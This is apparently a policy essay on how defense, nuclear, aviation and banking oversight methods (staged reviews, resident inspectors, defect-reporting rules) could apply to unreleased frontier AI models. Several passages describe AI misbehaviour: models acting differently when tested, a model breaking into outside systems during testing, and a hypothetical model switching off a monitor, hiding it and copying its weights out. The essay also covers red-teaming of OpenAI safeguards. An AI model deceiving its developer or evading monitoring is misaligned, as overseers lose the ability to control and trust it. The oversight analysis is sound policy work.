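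The Navy was paying for the frigate and could have waited, so lack of access or authority doesn't explain the program's problems. GAO had warned for more than a decade about building ships before their designs were finished. Officials in a hurry can still go ahead when a review gives them good reasons to stop.

### What a staged review of a training run might look like

A government could adapt the same sequence to a frontier model:

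| Review | When it would take place | What officials would examine |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements | Before the company commits most of the computing power | The model's intended uses, the dangerous abilities the company will test for, and the results that would make it pause |
| System functional | While the company plans the run | The safeguards, who will have access, and which outside systems the model may use |
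| Preliminary design | Before the main training run | Results from smaller models, the choice of training data, security for the weights, and the evaluation plan |
| Critical design | Just before the main run, then at set points during it | The final training setup, then evaluations of intermediate versions |
| Test readiness | Before any evaluation that could cause harm | The version under test, the isolation of the test computers, and the criteria for passing |
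| System verification | Before the company's staff start using the model widely | Evaluation results and tests of the safeguards |
| Physical configuration audit | Before wide internal use and again before release | Whether the weights and safeguards in use are the ones the company tested |

The preliminary review would probably be the most useful for preventing harm, because the company would not yet have spent most of its computing budget and there would be no powerful new model to steal or misuse. Officials could ask the company to remove dangerous material from the training data, improve its security or add a missing evaluation. Like Milestone B, the review would come just before a large financial commitment, although the money would be the company's own.

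The sequence of reviews stops fitting AI development at the critical design review. A contractor can finish the drawings for a ship or a missile before building it, and engineers can use them to calculate much of how it will perform. An AI developer can also specify the training code, data, network size and computing power before training. But these plans describe how to produce the model, and they don't show in any detail what it will be able to do.

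Developers can partly predict the result by training smaller models and using them to estimate how much better a larger one will predict text. Those estimates are a weaker guide to whether the larger model will be able to break into a computer network or will behave differently when it recognizes a test. A developer could therefore have the equivalent of 100 percent of its drawings ready and still not know what officials most want to know.

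Earned value reports would have a similar problem. They could show that a company had used 60 percent of the planned computing power at 60 percent of the expected cost, but not whether the model had become dangerous.

The critical review would therefore have to continue during training. The developer could save an intermediate version after using a set amount of computing power, evaluate it, and compare the results with its forecast. A result far above the forecast would bring the next review forward. This process is closer to the cycles of testing and revision that GAO now recommends than to the traditional sequence of defense reviews.

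A model in training is easier to pause for review than a half-built ship, because the company can save the weights and resume later, although idle chips are expensive. But the intermediate version may already be able to cause harm, as OpenAI models did when they broke into Hugging Face during testing. The test readiness review would therefore have to come much earlier than it does for a weapon, before the first risky evaluation.

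The physical configuration audit might be easier for a model than for a weapon. A computer can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the weight files, which would almost certainly change if the files did. Officials could confirm in minutes that the company was using the weights it had tested. They would still have to check the filters, monitoring and access limits separately, because a company can change these without changing the weights.

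## Inspectors on site and the right to look

A contractor knows the date of a design review and can prepare for it. Some agencies also keep inspectors at factories and power plants, where they can watch ordinary work and talk to the people doing it. Most of these inspectors monitor production or operation after officials have approved a design. Their methods are still relevant to unreleased AI models, because a developer's staff may use a model every day for months before the public can.

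### Inspection under a defense contract

The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) monitors contractors' work for the military services. It has about 9,200 employees for more than 18,000 contractor locations. Some employees work permanently at contractors' plants, but many suppliers see DCMA staff only on visits.

The standard clause for fixed-price supply contracts lets government staff inspect and test goods wherever and whenever practicable, including while the contractor is making them. The contractor must run an inspection system acceptable to the government, show officials its inspection records, and give them reasonable help and facilities at no extra charge. Inspectors must not unduly delay the work. These rights cover only what the government is buying, so the clause would not let an inspector examine an airliner that the same company is building for an airline.

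The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) reports to the Pentagon's acquisition chief, not to the service that ordered the weapon. This separation protects its staff somewhat from the pressure of a program's schedule. But they send their findings to the service's program manager and contracting officer, and the program manager can still decide to accept a problem they report.

*Workforce Modeling at the Defense Contract Management Agency Provides Useful Estimates* (Gates, Bicksler and Wingfield, 2026) reports that DCMA's own model put its needs at about 12,795 people for fiscal year 2024. Its present staff is about 28 percent smaller. Agencies have an interest in estimating high, but Gates and colleagues considered the model sound enough for planning budgets. GAO reported that DCMA once expected to grow from about 9,300 civilian employees in 2008 to 13,400 by 2015. It is now back to roughly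 its 2008 size.

### The exception for commercial products

The government gives up most of this access when it buys something that companies also sell to the public. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long directed agencies to rely on a commercial seller's existing quality assurance system instead of inspecting and testing goods before delivery. The main exception is for markets where buyers customarily inspect goods during production. Officials can still test what they receive and reject it if it does not meet the contract.

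This makes sense for a laptop. Many other customers would notice a bad battery, and a manufacturer might refuse government orders if each one came with inspectors.

An AI model that anyone can subscribe to would normally count as commercial too. Even an unreleased successor might qualify, because the definition includes products that have evolved from a commercial one and will reach the market in time for delivery. The government could therefore become one of a developer's largest customers without having any right to see how the developer trains or tests its next model.

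Other customers are also a weaker check on an AI model than on a laptop. They will notice if the model writes bad code, but they have little reason to find out whether it could help someone build a weapon, and the victims of that weapon may not be customers. And they cannot report problems with a model that only the developer's staff can use.

An agency could ask for more, such as early evaluation results, as a condition of a large order. If outside testers regularly examined models before release, officials could also argue that early inspection was normal practice in the AI market. But a developer with plenty of private customers could turn down the order.

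### When the Pentagon gave up insight

In the 1990s, the Pentagon reduced its insight into some weapons that had no commercial market. Under an approach called "total system performance responsibility," it made one contractor responsible for getting a whole system to work, asked for fewer reports and relied on a smaller government staff. Officials hoped to save money and let companies work more as they did for private customers.

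The Air Force took this approach with the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of satellites that detect missile launches. Lockheed Martin won the contract in 1996. The program's first high-orbit satellite was due in 2002 but did not launch until 2011, and the program's cost more than tripled.

A joint task force of the Defense Science Board and the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board reviewed military space programs in 2003 and concluded that the government's ability to manage them had seriously eroded. On the infrared satellites, officials had given the contractor responsibilities that belonged to the government, such as managing the system's requirements. The Air Force had by then restructured the program and taken a more active role, but costs continued to rise.

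The task force also blamed inadequate funding and optimistic planning, so the loss of insight cannot explain the whole overrun, but it probably made problems harder to notice early. The government was also slow to rebuild its insight because it had lost many of the people who knew how to use it. A government that accepts AI developers' assurances today could have the same difficulty if it later decided to check them.

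### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC's regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, gives inspectors access without a contract. Anyone who holds or applies for a reactor licence must let the agency inspect relevant records, premises and activities. On request, a plant's owner must provide a private office free of charge. Inspectors assigned to the site get "immediate unfettered access," equivalent to that of regular employees, once they have passed the identity, security and radiation checks. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

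The NRC tried out resident inspectors in 1974 and launched the full program in 1978, a year before the Three Mile Island accident. In 2022 it had about 150, with at least two at each plant and some at fuel factories and construction sites. They read control room logs, watch tests and repairs, and check that the plant has fixed the problems it recorded. Employees can bring safety concerns directly to the inspectors, who report to NRC management. The agency publishes its assessment of each plant every quarter.

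Inspectors with this much access can still miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. GAO found in 2004 that the NRC had inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant from its own inspections. Inspectors had seen signs of the leak without recognizing what they meant.

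Residents are mostly generalists. In an early report to Congress, the NRC acknowledged that no single inspector knew every technical area and said specialists from its regional offices would fill the gaps. The agency is now reducing that support. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), recent and proposed changes cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent. Each plant keeps its two residents, but they take over some subjects from the specialists, and the commissioners told staff to train the residents for that work (Herrera (2026), in *Staff Requirements*).

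The NRC justifies the cut by citing 25 years of safe operation and inspections that took many hours but found very little. That argument is reasonable for an industry with such a record, but frontier AI does not have one. The NRC also has fewer people to send. It had a net loss of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2026).

### Following the work to suppliers

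The NRC also inspects vendors, the companies that supply safety-related parts and services for reactors. These inspections come closer to examining a product under development, because inspectors can watch a vendor design and test a part, and the NRC inspects some vendors to support its reviews of new designs. The NRC's manual *Vendor Inspections* (2023) tells inspectors to give 30 days' notice in most cases, but they can arrive unannounced.

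Many vendors have no NRC licence, so their customers impose the quality requirements on them by contract. If a vendor breaks a requirement, the NRC issues a notice of nonconformance. A similar rule for AI could let officials inspect a developer's work at the outside companies that test its models or run its computers.

But the NRC inspects few vendors. In fiscal year 2025, it carried out 13 vendor inspections and issued eight nonconformances. In 2010, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Vendor Inspection Program* found that the office responsible for new reactors did not know how many vendors there were.

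### FAA inspectors at Boeing

Before a company can mass-produce an aircraft under its own quality system, it needs a production certificate from the FAA. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires any company that holds or applies for one to let the FAA inspect its quality system, facilities, technical data and products. Inspectors can also watch tests, including those at a supplier's factory. They work for FAA managers, who assign their audits.

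On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX in flight, about two months after Boeing had delivered the aircraft. The FAA had completed more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, though its policy required only 54. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) nevertheless found the FAA's oversight process ineffective.

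FAA inspectors chose what to audit largely from their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor that day. They rarely came unannounced or outside the weekday first shift, although Boeing did some tasks, such as pressurizing aircraft, at other times. The FAA's database recorded a manufacturing process only if an inspector found something wrong with it, so nobody could tell which of the more than 6,800 final assembly processes the agency had never examined. At the 787 factory, Boeing kept data on which areas and shifts had to redo the most work, but inspectors did not ask for it.

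The FAA had the legal right to see nearly all of this, but it chose poorly where to look. An AI regulator with full access to a developer's records could easily make the same mistake.

After the accident, the FAA put more people on the factory floor. Its administrator, Mike Whitaker, told senators that 11 inspectors at Boeing's plant in Renton, Washington, could now "walk the line and talk to employees" (FOX 13 Seattle's *FAA assigned 11 inspectors to oversee 12K Boeing employees*). Several senators thought 11 was too few for a plant with 12,000 workers. The agency planned to add 55 inspectors across Boeing and its supplier Spirit by the end of 2024 (Anchorage Daily News' *FAA’s failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024)). But in March 2026, a Transportation Department watchdog told Congress that the FAA was still short of inspectors and sometimes did virtual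 inspections when someone would usually need to be on site (Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026)).

### A proposal for AI companies

Some researchers want permanent supervisors for frontier AI developers. Bennett calls the idea "dedicated continuous supervision", in which a team follows one company all the time, gets to know it well and can demand information at any time. The proposal builds on Peter Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* and borrows more from banking than from nuclear power. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* says that bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at all levels, evaluate new products before they go on sale and require changes. The power to require changes gives them oversight as well as insight.

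Bennett argues partly from speed, since a model may become dangerous during training or internal use, between scheduled inspections. Companies can also learn to satisfy fixed reporting requirements without becoming safer, but they would find it harder to prepare for a supervisor who may ask about anything.

Such close attention is expensive, but Bennett thinks the stakes justify it, and only three to six American companies are at the frontier. In 2014, the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At that rate, five AI developers would need 75 to 100 supervisors, fewer than the NRC has at reactors. The companies could pay for them through fees. Hiring enough people who understand frontier models and would accept a government salary may be harder than funding the positions.

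Supervisors would want to see whatever evidence the company's own safety team relies on. This would include the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, logs of its outputs with customers' names removed, and tests of helpful-only versions. They might sometimes need the training data or the weights. Bennett expects them to have little interest in the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Supervisors would also meet the company's staff regularly and could try to repeat an evaluation that gave a surprising result.

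Bennett does not think supervisors need a permanent office at the company, because they can read most of this material remotely. They would examine the weights on site, so that the government did not hold a second copy for someone to steal. The FAA's experience suggests that they should visit more often than that. An employee worried about a test may be more willing to mention it to an inspector in the corridor than on a scheduled video call.

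Supervisors could not study everything with equal care. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes three levels of bank supervision: automated checks of routine documents, continuous monitoring of the bank's own risk reports and audits, and full examinations of the most serious risks. At an AI developer, software might flag a sudden rise in a model's score on a hacking test, and a supervisor could then decide whether to investigate.

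It is less clear when supervisors should intervene. Banks and reactors have established measures of risk, and AI models do not. Bennett argues that this strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules. The argument holds for gathering information, but without an agreed limit, a supervisor will struggle to defend an order to stop a training run. Congress would also have to grant the power to intervene. Bills to place evaluators in AI companies would begin to do this, but constitutional limits on inspection could restrict that power.

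Bank supervisors have hesitated to act even with established measures. When several American banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023, the government took what Tarullo (2026) calls "extraordinary measures" to keep the trouble from spreading. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank still had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed.

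### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when officials put the interests of the companies they regulate ahead of the public's. An official may hope for a well-paid job at the company, or may come to share its outlook after years of working with its staff. Bennett accepts that close supervision increases this danger, because supervisors make many decisions by judgment and in private. Congress had the same worry about resident inspectors when their program was new.

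Wills proposes moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years. The NRC already limits resident inspectors to seven years at a plant, discourages them from attending social events with its employees, and makes them disclose earlier relationships. Rotation is harder with so few AI developers. Each supervisor would move to a direct competitor, which might make both companies less willing to share secrets. Five years is also a long time in AI, but a much shorter term would lose the detailed knowledge that dedicated teams are supposed to build.

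Staff shortages can also interfere with such rules. In 2025 the NRC missed its target for keeping resident inspectors objective through varied experience. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) attributes the miss to the government shutdown. Seven resident offices were less than 90 percent staffed that year.

Rotating on-site inspectors would not protect a regulator from capture higher up. Before workers found the damage at Davis-Besse, NRC managers had let the plant postpone a safety inspection. The agency's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to limit the owner's financial losses.

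Wills would also make supervisors wait several years before they could work for a company they had supervised. This would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it could deter the AI researchers whom the government most needs to recruit. A shorter wait, or one that applied only to the company in question, would deter fewer of them.

Another of Wills's remedies is to have several agencies supervise the same company, so that the company can't escape oversight by capturing just one. Silicon Valley Bank had both state and federal supervisors, and neither made it correct its problems in time. Overlapping supervision may help against capture, but it does little if every agency is reluctant to act.

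The most promising remedy for AI may be for one team to examine the same issue at every company, which bank supervisors call a horizontal examination. Because there are only a few developers, the team could run the same hacking evaluation on each one's newest internal model and compare the safeguards. A supervisor who had come to regard one company's weak security as normal would then see that its competitors did better. The comparison would not reveal a weakness that every company shared, so the team would still need some tests that no company had designed.

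## Duties to report defects, and how they would apply to AI developers

A duty to report defects requires a company to tell the government about a serious safety problem even if no official has asked. This matters because inspectors with the right to examine everything can still look in the wrong place, as the FAA's did at Boeing. Nuclear and aviation companies have had such duties since the 1970s. AI developers now have some too, but most of those duties apply only after someone has been harmed.

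The two older rules have confusingly similar numbers. The nuclear rule is Part 21 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 21), and the aviation rule is section 21.3 of Title 14 (14 CFR 21.3).

### What nuclear companies must report

Congress created the duty to report nuclear defects in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which also set up the NRC. Directors and responsible officers must "immediately notify" the agency of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. The NRC issued its detailed rule in 1977, and the eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (2026) has the current text.

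The rule applies to companies that hold or apply for an NRC licence, build a nuclear facility, or apply for a design certification. It also applies to suppliers of "basic components," the parts a reactor needs to contain its coolant, shut down safely or limit the effects of an accident. Related design, testing and consulting services count as basic components, so a laboratory that tests a safety valve can have the same duty as the factory that makes it.

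A deviation is a departure from the technical requirements in a purchase contract or an approved design. For example, if a contract requires a valve to close within five seconds and one batch takes eight, that batch has a deviation. The deviation becomes a defect if the manufacturer has delivered the valves and an evaluation shows that the delay could create a substantial safety hazard, meaning a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the public's protection. If the evaluation finds no such hazard, the manufacturer does not have to report the deviation, but it must keep the evaluation for five years, and NRC inspectors can read it.

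### From discovery to notification

The company has 60 days to evaluate the deviation after completing the document that first identifies it. If the evaluation will take longer, the company must send the NRC an interim report by the end of the 60 days, describing the deviation and giving the date it expects to finish.

Once the evaluation finds a defect, the company has five working days to inform a director or responsible officer. That person must notify the NRC by fax or telephone within two days of learning of the defect, and in writing within 30 days. The written report covers the hazard, the location of the affected parts, and who will fix them and when.

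Companies must report defects "immediately," but the rule's time limits let a company wait more than two months after discovering a defect before notifying the NRC. However, companies must also finish their evaluations as soon as practicable.

A small supplier may not know what its part does inside a reactor. If it cannot evaluate a deviation, it has five working days to tell its customers, who then do the evaluation. Every purchase document for a basic component must state that Part 21 applies, which passes the duty down the supply chain. Suppliers of ordinary commercial goods are exempt. Before a plant can use a standard relay from a catalog in a safety system, someone must verify the characteristics that matter for safety. Whoever does this takes on the duty to report defects in the relay.

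A director or officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC faces a personal civil penalty, and willful violations can be crimes. Executives may delegate the notice but remain responsible for it. A penalty for knowingly failing to report could tempt executives not to ask about defects. The five-day rule reduces that temptation by requiring the company to tell them.

### Reports during construction

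After the NRC issues a construction permit, the permit holder must follow 10 CFR 50.55(e), which now applies to TerraPower's plant at Kemmerer. The rule also requires permit holders to tell their responsible officer about any significant breakdown in their quality assurance program. The NRC's inspection manual limits this requirement to breakdowns that could have produced a defect in a basic component.

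Part 53, the NRC's new licensing framework, has a nearly identical rule. The eCFR's *Reporting of defects and noncompliance* (2026) requires a company to report such a breakdown whether or not a defect resulted. For example, if inspectors had been signing off on welds without examining them, the company might have to report this even if every weld turned out to be sound. The NRC could then learn about the failed inspections before anyone knew whether any welds were defective.

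According to an NRC comparison of the rules, only the permit holder has to notify the NRC under 50.55(e), while every company with a duty to report under Part 21 must do so directly. Requiring only one company to report avoids duplicate notices, but the permit holder also has the most to lose from a construction delay.

In September 2026 the NRC proposed to "clarify and update" its defect reporting requirements, gHale reported, as part of the overhaul that followed Executive Order 14300. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists Part 21 among the affected regulations. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives March 31, 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

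### The aviation duty

The FAA adopted its rule in 1970. Some commenters on the proposal had suggested alternatives, and the FAA replied that it had always wanted closer liaison with manufacturers but that this was no substitute for a regulation.

The FAA rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lists 13 occurrences, including fires caused by faulty equipment, toxic gas in the cabin, engine failures, and flight control problems that interfere with normal control of the aircraft. A manufacturer that holds a type certificate or certain other FAA approvals must report any failure or defect that it determines has caused one of these. It must also report a defect that could cause one, if the product has left its quality system. Neither duty depends on a departure from a specification. The list was the same in 2024.

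The company must report within 24 hours of determining that a reportable problem has occurred, although a report due on a weekend can wait until Monday. It does not have to report a failure caused by improper maintenance or use, or one someone else has already reported. Failures of foreign-made products are also exempt in some cases, because the FAA relies on the other country's regulator.

According to the FAA's *Manufacturers Reporting Failures, Malfunctions, or Defects* (2010), for example, an engine maker need not report a safe in-flight shutdown caused by poor maintenance, but it should report a nut whose hidden defect made it crack when a mechanic tightened it as instructed.

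The aviation rule can give a company more time than the nuclear industry's 60 days, even though its deadline is 24 hours. The 24 hours start only when the company reaches its determination, and the rule sets no deadline for that. In the FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements*, the company investigates an event before deciding whether to report it. A manufacturer could therefore investigate for three months and still report on time, while a nuclear company would have had to send an interim report after 60 days.

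### When the duties begin

The aviation rule gives officials almost no insight into development. The FAA tells manufacturers they need not report a defect they find during normal manufacturing if the product has not left their quality system. A company developing its first aircraft may not hold any of the approvals that bring it under the rule. During certification, the FAA has to learn about problems in other ways, such as through test reports and the disclosure of safety critical information.

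The nuclear duty can start earlier, because an error in a certified or approved design can be a defect even if nobody has built the reactor. Part 21 also applies to a company whose design certification is still under review, and it treats design information "to be approved" as a basic component. But a faulty component counts as a defect only after delivery, and a faulty part of a plant only once the builder has offered it to the purchaser for acceptance.

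The rule normally does not cover a company that is in early talks with the NRC and has not yet applied for anything. Even after the company applies, a poor test result for an unfinished part may not count as a deviation, because no contract or approved design yet sets a requirement for the part. The NRC learned of the problems with NuScale's emergency valves because it was reviewing the design. At that stage, design review is a more dependable way to learn of problems than the reporting rule.

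For a frontier model, a duty that began on delivery would miss the whole period of internal deployment.

### How many reports arrive, and what goes missing

About 2,000 companies and other organizations fall under Part 21, but they submit few reports. In 2023, the NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 21* estimated 43 submissions a year, down from 88 in the previous estimate. The 43 consisted of nine interim reports, 16 initial notifications and 18 written reports. Since one defect usually leads to both an initial notification and a written report, the expected number of separate defects was smaller.

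The NRC attributed the decline to the end of most reactor construction and the closure of some plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute counted about 53 reports a year on the NRC's website, but the NRC replied that its count included voluntary reports and some filed under other rules. The NRC has used Part 21 reports to warn other plants that might have the same faulty part, so a single report can prevent several failures.

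A small number of reports could mean that serious defects are rare or that companies do not report all of them. In 2011, the NRC's inspector general found that some plant owners were failing to report defects because they misunderstood how Part 21 related to their other reporting duties. The NRC's *Part 21 Reports* page now links to plant event reports that may describe defects, but the agency has not verified that they do.

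The best-known failure to pass on a warning came before the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and the operators turned off emergency cooling too early. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned in a February 1978 memo that the same mistake could be much more dangerous in other conditions, and recommended new instructions for operators. In March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake, and the core partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that Babcock & Wilcox had not sent the new instructions to its customers by then. In 1980 the NRC proposed a $100,000 fine against the company for failing to report safety information.

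Dunn warned mainly about what operators had learned to do, which is harder to recognize as a defect than a valve that closes too slowly. Software developers could easily have the same difficulty.

In one example from aviation, the Boeing 737 MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but on most of the aircraft the alert did not work. Boeing said in May 2019 that its engineers had discovered this in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. A company review concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety, so Boeing planned to fix it in a later software update. The company did not tell the FAA until after the Lion Air crash in October 2018.

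Boeing may not have broken 14 CFR 21.3, because a missing alert is hard to match to any of the 13 occurrences it lists. The FAA later rated the problem as low risk, but said that earlier communication would have helped prevent confusion. The case shows how much reporting depends on the company's own judgment, because once Boeing had decided that the problem was harmless, it had no reason to report it within 24 hours.

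### The deadlines for AI developers

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers that fail to report face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53, unlike nuclear law, has no personal penalty for executives.

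SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorized access or changes to them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a weapon or cyberattack that kills many people
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

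Only the last, a model deceiving its developer, can occur without harm to anyone, and it does not count if it happens during a test designed to provoke it. If an unreleased model broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, but injured nobody, the developer would probably have to report the break-in only if the model had also deceived the developer in this way.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

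In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay." A voluntary code of practice gives companies that sign it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The five-day category includes the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody has yet used them to cause harm.

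These deadlines are shorter than the nuclear industry's, but most of the events that trigger them are later and more serious. AI developers mostly have to report accidents that have already happened, while a nuclear company also has to report a valve that could fail in an accident.

### One test result under each set of rules

In a hypothetical case, a developer has promised in its published safety framework not to release a model that can break into a well-defended company network in more than 20 percent of attempts, unless it adds stronger safeguards. On Monday, February 1, 2027 (day 0), a new model succeeds in 34 percent of attempts. The tester finishes a memo about the result on day 3. The developer plans to release the model on day 30, and hundreds of its employees are already using it.

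Read literally, Part 21 would not require the developer to report anything, because the developer has not delivered the model and no contract or approved design sets the 20 percent limit. If lawmakers adapted the rule to treat the threshold as a technical requirement and internal use as delivery, the deadlines would run from the memo on day 3. The evaluation or an interim report would be due on day 63. If the company completed the evaluation that day and found a defect, it would have to inform a responsible officer by day 70 and the government by day 72. The written report would be due on day 100, when the model would already have been on sale for more than two months.

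The construction-stage rule and its Part 53 version have the same deadlines. These rules could matter more if the company's earlier tests had used broken software that understated the model's abilities. That would resemble a breakdown in quality assurance, which the company would have to report even if the faulty tests had done no damage.

An equivalent of the aviation rule would not apply before release. The company would have to report by day 31 if it had already determined that the model's hacking ability was a defect that could lead to a listed event. It might instead decide that its new safeguards had solved the problem.

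The test result would not trigger the incident-reporting deadline in California or New York, since nobody has come to harm and the model has not deceived anyone. It would not count as a serious incident in the EU either. Officials might still learn of it through other duties, such as California's reports on internal use.

Now suppose that on day 5 an engineer discovers that the model switched off a monitoring program during ordinary coding work and hid this from the company. If this behavior showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company would have to report it to New York by day 8 and to California by day 20. If the company also discovered on day 5 that the model had copied its weights to an outside server, and had signed the EU code, it would have until day 10 to report the breach.

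| Rule | Does the test result alone start a clock? | When the first notice could be due |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR Part 21 | No | Day 63, if the rule treated the threshold as a requirement and internal use as delivery |
| 10 CFR 50.55(e) and the Part 53 version | No | Day 63, on the same assumptions |
| 14 CFR 21.3 | Not before release | Day 31, if the company considered the ability a reportable defect |
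| California | No | Day 20, if the model also deceived its developer |
| New York | No | Day 8, if the model also deceived its developer |
| EU code of practice | No | Day 10, if the model also copied its weights to an outside server |

None of the incident rules here would clearly require the company to tell officials about the test result before release. A careful company could do so anyway, but the government would be relying on its goodwill.

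### What would count as a defect in a model?

The nuclear rule for reporting defects depends on a specification. An engineer can tell that a valve is defective by comparing it with a drawing, but a frontier model has no complete specification to compare it with, and shorter reporting deadlines would not solve this problem.

The word "defect" is also a poor description of dangerous abilities. The model in the example did exactly what the testers asked, and the problem was that it did so too well. A bank that hired the developer to test its network might consider the same ability a valuable feature.

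The developer's published safety framework could substitute for a specification. It may already set thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe the safeguards a model needs above them. A regulator could treat crossing a threshold as a deviation, and crossing it without the promised safeguards as a defect. This would be fairly easy to apply because the company would have set its limits before it knew the model's results.

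A developer that had to report every threshold crossing would have a reason to set its thresholds high or describe them vaguely. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for developers' frameworks, so two companies could get the same test result and only the more cautious one would have to report it. A company could also revise its framework after getting a result it didn't want to report. A regulator could reduce that problem by judging each model against the framework in force when training began.

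A behavior specification is closer to an engineering document. Some developers publish long descriptions of how their models should treat instructions, handle dangerous requests and tell the truth. If a model lied to a user in violation of its specification, that would be a deviation in much the same sense as a valve that is slower than its specification allows.

A duty to report every deviation from a model's behavior specification would be hard to apply because there could be so many. If a model answered a billion requests a day and deviated in one of every 100,000, it would produce 10,000 deviations daily. Few would be dangerous, but someone would have to decide which ones, and many would be debatable because the specifications rely heavily on judgment. The duty would also miss a hypothetical model that could break into a company's network but followed every instruction properly.

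The FAA's approach of listing reportable events seems the most promising. It does not require a complete specification, and it treats every company alike. A list for unreleased models could include:

- a test result above a dangerous-ability threshold, whether the government or the company set it
- a large, unexpected increase in a dangerous ability between two versions of a model
- access by a model to an outside system without permission
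- theft or unauthorized copying of the weights, whether or not anyone has come to harm
- the failure of an important safeguard or monitoring system
- the discovery that an important evaluation was invalid, or that staff had skipped it

The last item adapts the nuclear rule on quality assurance breakdowns. Without it, a company could avoid reporting a bad test result by not running the test.

A list will always be incomplete. The FAA could write a list that lasted because engines and brakes had failed in known ways for decades, but a new AI model may fail in a way nobody has thought to include. A general category for other serious risks would help, but the company would again have to judge what belongs in it. The regulator would also need to update the list much more often than the FAA does.

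The nuclear rule would be a better model for the deadlines, with some changes. The reporting period should start when a test produces the result, not when the company finishes its analysis or releases the model. The company could send an initial notice within three days, stating only what happened and what remains uncertain, and follow it with a fuller report. In the invented case, officials would learn of the result by day 3, almost four weeks before the planned release. Some early notices would be false alarms, so the regulator should not penalize companies for sending them.

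Lawmakers could also extend the reporting duty to suppliers, as Part 21 does. An outside laboratory that tests a model often signs a confidentiality agreement with the developer. If its contract had to include a duty to report defects directly to the government, the government would no longer rely on the developer alone to learn of them. Laboratories that depend on a few developers for work might still hesitate to report, so there is good reason to make their executives personally responsible too.

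Ziosi notes that California will have to decide how to sort the incident reports it receives. A broader list of what developers must report would add to that work, but the amount looks manageable. The NRC allows 49 hours of staff time for each Part 21 issue. If five AI developers each sent two reports a week, the government would receive 520 a year, which about 13 full-time employees could review at the NRC's rate.

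## What governments can see of unreleased AI models today

Some AI developers let government staff test their models, and several laws require developers to submit documents, so officials could learn of a worrying test result before release. But most of these arrangements start only when the developer is almost ready to launch the model, and much of what officials get is the developer's own description.

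### Testing by invitation

The American and British governments each run an institute that tests frontier models, but neither institute can demand access to the models. The UK AI Security Institute opened in 2023 under an earlier name. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, is best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives its current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

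In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. The announcement set no minimum time for testing and gave the institute no power to delay a launch. Testing therefore begins when the company decides a model is ready to share.

This is much like pre-application engagement at the NRC, except that no permit depends on it. AI testers can also use the product itself, while the NRC staff who assessed the Natrium reactor had to work from documents and calculations.

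### A British test of OpenAI's safeguards

The British institute's work with OpenAI in 2025 is one of the better documented cases. In May, its staff began trying to get around the safeguards meant to stop people from using two unreleased products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, to make biological weapons. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, on July 17 and GPT-5 on August 7, so the testers had roughly two months before the first launch and three before the second.

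According to OpenAI's account that September, the testers could use helpful-only versions of the models and unreleased prototypes of the safeguards. They could also read internal policies and the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for dangerous conversations. OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could attack others separately, because a strong first layer of defense might have hidden weaknesses in the second.

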